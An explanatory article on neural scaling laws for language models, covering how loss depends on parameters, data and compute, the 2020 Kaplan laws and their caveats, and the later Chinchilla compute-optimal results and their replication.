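# Scaling laws as partial theories: what they predict about a language model's loss and what they leave out

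## What a scaling law is and why it counts as a partial theory

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers train a series of models, from very small to fairly large, plot each model's error against its size, and find that the points lie close to a simple curve. They can then extend the curve to estimate a model's error before training it. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists work on such curves going back to 1994, but most discussion about language models starts from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

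Scaling laws are useful in practice because estimating a model's loss with them costs far less than a large training run. For this reason, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives them as an important example of successful prediction in AI, and adds that predictability in other key areas of the field remains limited.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, and the length of that list is its vocabulary size, V. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. The preceding text can narrow down the next word a good deal, as "The cat jumped on the" does in an example from *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing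 and Gomez-Lavin, 2024). During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model slightly to raise that token's probability. Nobody has to label the text, since each passage already contains the answers.

The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. If that probability was 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats. (Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, as bits are for logarithms to base 2.) A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Researchers average this over many tokens of held-out text, which was not used in training, and call the average the cross-entropy loss, L. A model that spread its probability evenly over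 all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A model with a loss of 2.3 nats does as well as one that always narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens.

### Parameters, data and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan and colleagues write N for the number of parameters, excluding the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into the lists of numbers that the rest of the network works on. The exclusion matters for small models because embeddings can make up most of their parameters. In a standard Transformer, the network design that the 2020 laws describe, N is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters and 80 million parameters in its vocabulary table. A model with 2 layers and a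 width of 128 has about 390,000 non-embedding parameters and 6.4 million in its vocabulary table.

Data, D, is the number of tokens used in training. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and a short argument gives a good estimate of it. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and this costs about twice as much, 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over D tokens:

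C ≈ 6ND

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate ignores part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues judged this part small for most of their models but warned that leaving it out could distort the results for very long texts.

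With a fixed compute budget, training a larger model means training it on less text. For example, 6 × 10²⁰ operations can train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens or one with 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Loss is higher than necessary if the model is too small to make full use of the text or too large to be trained well on so little of it. The compute-optimal split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for the budget.

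### Exponents and coefficients

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The area of a square is a power law of its side with an exponent of 2: double the side and the area becomes four times as large, whatever the side was to begin with. For the loss, the simplest version is

L = a / N^α

where α is the exponent and a the coefficient. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln L = ln a − α ln N, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The exponent sets the slope of the line and the coefficient sets its height.

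The slopes are shallow. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for parameters at about 0.076, so doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about nine thousand times as many.

When the exponent is small, a slight reduction in the coefficient lowers the loss as much as a large increase in model size. If a new training method left the slope unchanged but lowered the whole line by five percent, then by the arithmetic above it would match the gain from doubling the model at every size. A method that steepened the slope would have an advantage that grew with scale, though it might look worse than its rival in small experiments. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that changes of data and architecture mostly move the coefficients. That claim is contested, but the paper's algebra is useful either way. If the loss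 falls with the same exponent in N and in D, the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter stays constant as the budget grows, and the coefficients determine that number.

The coefficients in a scaling law depend on how the text is tokenized. Cutting the same text into longer tokens puts more information in each token, which raises the loss per token for models of every size. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expected a change of tokenization to rescale the loss, and said that the numerical values of their coefficients had no fundamental meaning.

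### Why the loss cannot fall to zero

The formula a / N^α approaches zero as N grows, but a language model's loss cannot. If writers continue a context with "mat" half the time and "sofa" the other half, the best possible predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives "mat" 0.25 and "sofa" 0.75 has an average loss of 0.84 nats. More training can remove the difference of about 0.14 nats but not the other 0.69.

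The same split holds in general. The loss is the entropy of the text (the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor) plus a gap between the true probabilities and the model's, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out, the gap is never negative and vanishes only when the two sets of probabilities coincide, while the entropy depends on the text alone. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same point with an omniscient predictor, whose loss still has a minimum above zero, and reserves the name "reducible error" for the remainder. A more realistic law therefore has a floor:

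L = E + a / N^α

Here E is the irreducible loss, the level that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses this form and interprets E as the entropy of the data. This interpretation assumes an unlimited model could match the data exactly. If an architecture could not, E would also include the loss caused by its shortcomings.

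When a scaling law includes a floor, E, its exponent describes only the part of the loss above that floor. If the loss is 2.5 nats and E is 1.5, only the remaining 1.0 follows the power law, so halving that part lowers the total to 2.0, a fall of 20 percent. On logarithmic axes, the total loss follows a curve that gradually flattens, and its slope at this point is 0.4 times the exponent. Exponents from fits with a floor are therefore not comparable with exponents from fits without one. No one can measure E directly for real text, so researchers estimate it from the fit as the level the curve appears to approach. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their main laws without a floor and saw no flattening at the largest scales they reached, but they acknowledged that the loss must eventually flatten because natural language has nonzero entropy.

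### Four questions to put to a law

A scaling law is a tested relation among a few measurable quantities. It is a partial theory because it predicts some outcomes within a range but doesn't explain why the relation holds or cover other outcomes. How partial it is depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Which quantity does it predict?
2. Over what range have researchers tested it?
3. What did they hold fixed?
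4. What does it leave out?

The 2020 law for parameters predicts the average loss, in nats per token, on held-out web text. It was fitted to models with 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, a span of more than six orders of magnitude. The companion law for data covers a little over two orders of magnitude, according to the paper's summary. All the models behind the parameter law were Transformers with the same tokenizer and the same source of text. The parameter law applies only when size is the bottleneck, meaning the model has had ample data and has trained nearly to convergence.

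If researchers hold a variable fixed in every experiment, it cannot appear in the resulting formula, so its effect is easy to miss. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* supports the search for further variables with an inequality from information theory, H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y), which means that knowing more about the conditions cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome. This assumes that the relationship between the variables and the outcome is already known. When researchers have to estimate that relationship from only forty training runs, a formula with ten variables may well predict worse than one with three.

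A scaling law for a model's final loss leaves out a lot. It does not describe how the model reached that loss. To study that, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved part-way through training. The law does not cover downstream tasks, such as answering questions or solving arithmetic problems, which test what a model can do. It also does not explain why it holds. Kaplan and colleagues listed this first among their caveats, writing that without a theory it is hard to tell in what circumstances the laws can be trusted. Without one, researchers can only report the range over which they have tested the laws.

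### Gases, springs and planets

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and which holds for very different gases. Their laws similarly relate loss, parameters and data, while most details of the network, such as its depth at a given size, hardly matter. Physicists later derived the gas law from the statistics of molecules. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar derivation of their own laws, a "statistical mechanics" underlying the "thermodynamics" they had observed, which might also show where the laws stop working.

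Scaling laws are a little less general than the ideal gas law, because their coefficients change with the tokenizer and the text, while the gas constant is the same for every gas. They are more like Hooke's law, in which a spring stretches in proportion to the pull. Each spring has its own stiffness, which has to be measured, and the law no longer holds once a strong enough pull damages the spring.

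In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the laws of Kepler, Hooke, Boyle and Ohm as regularities that scientists found by measurement and only later understood. They place scaling laws in the same category of simple empirical laws. Within one family of architectures, they write, compute, data and network size govern the final loss. They say nobody yet knows why the relation is a power law or what sets its exponent, but they regard the regularity itself as strong evidence that a simple explanation exists.

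This argument has some force, but the list contains only successes. The Titius–Bode rule, a simple numerical formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, fitted Uranus well but was badly wrong about Neptune, and nobody has found a deeper principle that justifies it. Simon and colleagues note that most aggregate measurements of a neural network do not appear to follow any simple and general law, so the fact that the loss does is no reason to expect the same of other quantities. They also want any future theory of learning to be "humble", with its limits taught alongside its results, as in physics.

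### Two claims about scale

People often cite scaling laws to support claims about much more than loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, held that neural networks trained with more data and compute generalize better and show new abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate this kind of claim from the regularity itself. Their weak scaling hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power law of compute, and their strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls.

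Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one as it stands, because proponents of the strong one do not specify which abilities will appear, or when. If an expected ability does not appear, they can always wait for a larger model. The two hypotheses are linked by a further conjecture that a network can predict text really well only by modelling the processes that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite some evidence for this conjecture, such as a model trained on the game Othello that built an internal representation of the board, but they regard it as unproven.

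Their test for the weak hypothesis is too loose. They would count it as refuted if the loss stopped falling with more compute, but every loss curve must flatten as it nears the entropy of the text. A defender could explain any flattening by raising the estimate of E. The hypothesis can be refuted only if its proponents specify a floor, an exponent and a range in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also call the weak hypothesis uninteresting apart from its link to abilities. This understates its value, since by their own account engineers use the laws to choose a model's size and the amount of training data.

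But they are right that the regularity does not establish the larger claim. Kaplan and colleagues had made much the same point by comparison with an economy, whose smooth overall growth does not show which technologies are behind it. One could accept the curve and still expect little from it. The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you*, also from the GPT-3 period, gives continued loss scaling as the first premise of the enthusiasts' argument. Its author expected that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was not. That forecast now looks wrong, but no measurement of loss could have settled the question at the time.

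## The experiments of Kaplan et al. in 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large datasets. In all four, the error fell as a power law of the amount of data. For language models the exponents were small, between 0.06 and 0.09, and a better network design lowered the error at every dataset size without changing the exponent.

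Those language models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI worked mainly with Transformers and measured the effects of model size and compute as well as data.

### The training runs

The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least three points of "karma" from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page interesting or useful. The collection contained 22.9 billion tokens, and the team reserved 660 million of them for testing.

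Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the network's depth and width, the length of the input passages, the number of training steps, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each parameter update. A typical run made 250,000 updates, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the largest dataset.

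The team ran a separate experiment for each law. To find the effect of size, they trained models of many sizes on all the text until the loss had nearly stopped falling. To find the effect of data, they trained one model with 36 layers and a width of 1,280 (about 700 million parameters) on subsets of the text. A model trained on a small subset eventually overfits, which means that it memorizes the passages it has seen and its loss on new text starts to rise. They therefore stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. To find the effect of compute, they compared the loss curves of all the models and took the lowest loss that any model had reached with each amount of computation.

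### One variable at a time

The three resulting laws are:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the third law, C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The large number in each formula is another form of the coefficient, and equals the value of N, D or C at which the loss would be 1 nat. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first law gives a loss of 2.3 nats.

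The exponents translate into the following gains.

| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data, D | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about a million times |

Each row applies only when nothing else limits the model's performance. Compute has the smallest exponent because it has to be split between a larger model and more training.

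The compute exponent also depends on a correction for batch size. Each update averages the adjustments computed from all the passages in a batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy average, so training needs fewer updates, but beyond a certain "critical" batch size, further increases save few updates. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depended on the loss, not directly on model size, and doubled with each 13 percent fall in loss. Their standard batch of about half a million tokens therefore wasted compute on small models, which have high losses. The raw measurements gave an exponent of 0.057. The team then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch, which gave an exponent of 0.050, and recommended this version for predictions. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the first exponent implies a loss 2.2 times lower and the second a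 loss 2.0 times lower.

The team tried other curves, including logarithms, and found that power laws fitted much better. They left single-layer models out of the fits for size and compute because the step from one layer to two produced a visible bump in the compute data. They also left the largest models out of the size fit because these had not fully converged, but reported that including them would have changed the fitted values only slightly.

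### Size and data together

The laws for N and D each assume that the other quantity is ample. To cover cases where both are limited, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The formula becomes a power law in N with exponent 0.74 × 0.103, or 0.076, when data is unlimited and the second term vanishes, and a power law in D when the model is unlimited and the first term vanishes.

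The loss depends mainly on the larger of the two terms in the sum. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens, the parameter term is about 3,500 and the data term about 800, so the model's size is the main limit on its loss. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 4 percent, from 2.37 to 2.28 nats. With 1 billion tokens, the data term rises to 18,000, and the same doubling lowers the loss by just 0.7 percent.

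Three principles led the team to this form. First, the formula had to allow for the constant factor by which a new tokenizer rescales the loss. Second, it had to reduce to the separate laws for N and D at the extremes. Third, for large datasets, the correction for limited data had to be a series in whole powers of 1/D. The team reasoned that overfitting comes from chance features of the sample, and that the variance due to chance falls in proportion to 1/D. The third principle is why N has an exponent inside the brackets and D does not. The team called this principle more speculative than the others and said that the good fit was the most important justification for the formula.

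In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a symmetrical alternative, with separate exponents for N and D inside the brackets and another outside. They did not use it because it broke the third principle and needed one more parameter. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, took up almost exactly this form, with a floor added. The law in common use by then adds a term for size to a term for data, which implies that the gain from extra data does not depend on the size of the model. Using a published set of 404 training runs, Videau and colleagues estimated how the gain from one quantity changes with the other, and found throughout that it depended on the other. On two sets of runs, their formula predicted the loss of models larger than those in the fit, or trained on more data, with at most about half the additive law's error. Kaplan and colleagues were right to couple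 size and data, though the evidence does not favour their way of tying the exponents together.

The joint formula also gives a rule for avoiding overfitting. Random variation between runs was about 0.02 nats, and to keep the effect of limited data within that margin a model needs roughly

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

tokens. A model eight times as large therefore needs only about five times as much text. For 1 billion parameters the rule gives about 23 billion tokens, roughly the size of WebText2, so only the largest models in the study were likely to overfit when trained on the full collection.

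### Size and training time

A second joint formula describes how the loss falls during training when data is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of updates the model would have needed to reach the same loss with a very large batch. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first term is 2.35 nats. The second term adds 0.31 nats after 10,000 updates and 0.05 after 100,000.

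The second term does not contain N, so models of all sizes approach their final loss along curves of the same shape. One could therefore estimate a run's final loss by fitting the early part of its curve. The formula fails at the very start of training, and Kaplan et al. acknowledged that the fits were imperfect. They had based L(N, D) on a set of principles, but for this formula they only suggested that the power law in S reflects how the loss behaves near a minimum.

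Larger models also needed fewer updates and less text than smaller models to reach a given loss. The advice on allocating compute relies on this result.

### The shape of the network and other kinds of text

For a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of width to depth, departed from the trend.

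A difference of 3 percent is small compared with the range of losses in the study, but under the size law, loss falls so slowly that a model would need about 1.5 times as many parameters to make up the difference. The result justifies leaving shape out of a formula that spans six orders of magnitude in N, but shape still matters to an engineer with a fixed budget.

The design of the network mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones, where prediction depends on using more of the preceding text.

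The team also took models trained on WebText2 and measured their loss on four other collections: two of books, English Wikipedia, and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. The loss was higher on these collections, but it fell along with the WebText2 loss as models grew, and the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. A half-trained large model and a fully trained small one with the same WebText2 loss also did about equally well on the other collections. For text of these kinds, then, one could predict the loss from the WebText2 loss after measuring the gap.

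### How to spend a compute budget

The formula for size and training time implies how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two. If a model is 1 percent larger, each update takes about 1 percent more compute, so the model gets about 1 percent fewer updates. The first term of the formula then falls by 0.077 percent of its value, and the second rises by 0.76 percent of its value. At the best size these changes cancel, so the second term is about a tenth of the first. Training should therefore stop while the loss is still about 10 percent above its final level. For the billion-parameter model above, that means stopping at about 2.6 nats, although the loss could eventually reach 2.35.

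Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers typically trained a model until its loss was 2 percent above the value it would reach at convergence. They calculated that a model with 2.7 times as many parameters, stopped at 10 percent above its own converged loss, would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute and about an eighth as many updates.

They also measured the best model size at each level of compute directly, and found

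N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The formula had predicted an exponent of 0.71 for N, so the two methods agreed closely. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Most of the extra text could go into larger batches, which many processors can share, so the number of successive updates would hardly grow. Kaplan et al. concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

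Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, write that this advice led developers in the following years to put more of their resources into model size and less into data. They attribute the error in the recommended split mostly to Kaplan et al. counting only non-embedding parameters and working with small models.

Readers in 2020 had reasons for caution. Models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. This tolerance is convenient for engineers, but it makes the best size hard to locate, and small errors in locating it at each budget can tilt the fitted exponent. Hestness and colleagues had also found that data should grow faster than model size. The best size for their word-level language model grew roughly as D^0.69, so doubling the model required about 2.7 times as much text. The overfitting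 rule of Kaplan and colleagues required 1.7 times as much, and their compute-efficient advice 1.3 times. The three figures are not strictly comparable, since Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for a given dataset and did not limit compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement in their review of related work but did not resolve it.

### Two laws that cross

The paper's laws contradict each other if extended far enough. Under its allocation advice, a compute-efficient run with C petaflop/s-days uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 tokens, each of them once. The data law limits how low the loss can go with that many tokens, however large the model. Because the number of tokens grows slowly, this limit falls only as about C^−0.026, while the compute law falls nearly twice as steeply, as C^−0.050. Both are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the compute law must eventually predict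 a lower loss than the data law allows.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens used | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 10⁴ | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 10⁶ | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of the laws must fail before that point. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two predictions cross at roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

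The warning was necessary because the two lines have such similar slopes that doubling one constant moves their crossing roughly tenfold. The table above uses the constants in the paper's appendix, which put the crossing at about 1.1 × 10⁴ petaflop/s-days. An equation in the main text has 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens instead of 2 × 10¹⁰, which moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days.

Kaplan et al. also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in its text. In that case, 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

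The crossing at 10⁴ petaflop/s-days is about 8.6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, about 24 times as many. It rates this estimate as low-precision, but even a crossing at 10⁵ petaflop/s-days would be well below the GPT-4 figure. For Grok-3, a later model from xAI, it estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 500 times the crossing.

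These models do not directly test the conjecture about entropy, because the crossing assumes that developers follow the 2020 advice to add text slowly, and they did not keep to it. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing by 6N gives about 16 trillion tokens. The model has fewer than half the parameters at the crossing point and about 16 times the tokens, so the data law sets a much lower limit on its loss than at the crossing point.

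*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, by largely the same team, found the same contradiction later in 2020 in models of small images. The learning curves of larger models came closer to the limit set by the data law, and the paper suggested that at some scale they might merge with it. From there on the loss would follow the data law, which would resolve the contradiction and change the best split between model size and data. The team called this a plausible hypothesis and said they did not know for certain. They also showed that changing the exponent for model size by 5 percent moved the crossing a long way.

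A simpler explanation is that the exponent for the growth of data with compute was too low. If the number of tokens grows as C^0.5, the limit from the data law falls as C^−0.048. That is almost the same rate as the compute law, so the two would cross only at a much larger amount of compute.

### Weak points in the evidence

The law for data rests on much less evidence than the law for size, because it comes from a single model and covers little more than two orders of magnitude. The smallest dataset, of 22 million tokens, did not fit the joint formula. One pass through it took only 40 updates, and the model overfitted very early. The team also used one fixed setting of dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and acknowledged that better techniques of this kind could change the results. The crossing is at 10¹² tokens, more than 40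 times the size of their largest dataset.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their laws without a floor, and the data in the range they studied could hardly have shown whether one was needed. Between 1 million and 1 billion parameters, the law for size falls from 4.02 to 2.38 nats. A curve with a floor of 1 nat and an exponent of 0.114 passes through the same two points. At about 32 million parameters, midway between those points on a logarithmic scale, the two curves differ by only 0.05 nats, which is also the variation between runs that the team reported for a small model. A fit to many models might detect a gap of that size, but only if the team had tuned all of them equally well. The gap grows to 0.22 nats at 10¹² parameters, where the law without a floor gives 1.41 nats and the curve with one gives 1.63.

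It took some time to estimate the floor for language. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* fitted floors for images and video but could not give a meaningful estimate for text, even with results from GPT-3.

Several of the paper's caveats concern the short training runs it recommends. The team suspected that runs stopped before convergence could benefit from higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each update), but they did not test this. They had little confidence in their formula for the critical batch size outside the range of losses they had seen. Their rule for choosing the learning rate, which gave smaller values to larger models, reaches zero at about 12 billion parameters, so nobody could have used it to train the far larger models that the laws recommended. Without a theory, the team could not tell which of these gaps would matter at larger scales.

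The strongest support for the compute law came from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, they trained eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The loss followed the predicted trend for another two orders of magnitude in compute, with only small departures. The exponent was 0.048, close to the earlier 0.050, even though the mix of text was slightly different and the passages were twice as long. Because the law came before the models, these runs tested its predictions. But they tested only one way of increasing size and data together, so they could not show whether smaller models trained on more text would have done better.

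## Later training runs that corrected the compute allocation

By early 2022 the largest language models included GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Despite their different sizes, each had trained on only about 300 billion tokens of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether smaller models trained on more text would have made better use of the same compute. They concluded that when model size doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team trained to test it.

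### Three estimates of the best size

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many models in the 2020 study had under 100 million. The team counted all parameters, including the embeddings, and used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget.

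For its first estimate, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. It then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The size of the model with the lowest loss grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

The second estimate used nine fixed compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best size, which grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. The same method gave exponents of 0.50 on a collection of web text and 0.53 on a collection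 of computer code.

For the third, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss that a model of limited size adds even with perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The published fit was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and it implied that the best size grows as C^0.46.

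### Deriving the best split

Since C = 6ND, a fixed budget allows D = C/(6N) tokens, and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Making the model 1 percent larger lowers the size term by α percent of its value. It also leaves 1 percent fewer tokens, which raises the data term by β percent of its value. At the best size the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Setting the derivative of L with respect to N to zero gives the same condition. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

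N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, size and data both grow as the square root of compute. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly than the size term, so data has to grow faster than size to keep the two terms in balance. The part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β).

This formula avoids the contradiction between the 2020 laws for data and compute because every model's predicted loss includes the whole data term and so cannot fall below the limit set by its training data.

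### A replication of the formula

The third estimate, 0.46, is slightly lower than the other two, but the difference becomes significant over a large increase in compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated why the estimate was lower. DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered it from a published figure. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they dropped five with extremely few tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the rest.

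| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for N, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" identifies two faults in DeepMind's original paper. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. The DeepMind team confirmed this and explained that they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them.

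The same fault made the original result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The standard error Besiroglu and colleagues found implies an 80 percent interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.54, which includes 0.5, the value at which model size and training data grow equally. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the top of that interval recommends a model about 1.4 times as large as the bottom does. The coefficient B is much less certain, with a standard error more than half the estimate.

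### One budget under each rule

Gopher's training took 5.76 × 10²³ operations. For a budget of C operations, the 2020 rule gives a model size of N = 1.3 billion × (C / (8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.73 parameters. The table compares the rule's result for Gopher's budget with the later estimates, and the last column shows the loss predicted by the re-estimated formula for each split between parameters and training tokens.

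| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 804 billion | 119 billion | 0.15 | 2.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss over all runs | 67 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1.97 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 1.98 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, re-estimated formula | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.97 |

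Under the 2020 rule, the model would be more than ten times as large as under the re-estimated formula and would be trained on less than a tenth of the text. The formula predicts a loss only 0.06 nats higher for this split, but 1.82 nats of the total are irreducible. The reducible part is 0.22 nats with the 2020 split and 0.16 with the best split. By the same formula, a well-balanced model could match the loss of the 2020 split with about 15 percent of the compute. The 2020 split is probably worse than this, since the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter had much higher losses than the formula predicts.

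Choosing among the later estimates hardly affects the loss. A model with 40 billion parameters is only slightly more than half the best size, but its predicted loss is within 0.004 nats of the minimum. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore good enough for most purposes.

### The test against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two rules on a small scale. For a training run of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters and their own rule gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model had the lower loss at the end of training.

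DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a varied collection of English documents. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4, and Chinchilla did worse on only four of the tasks.

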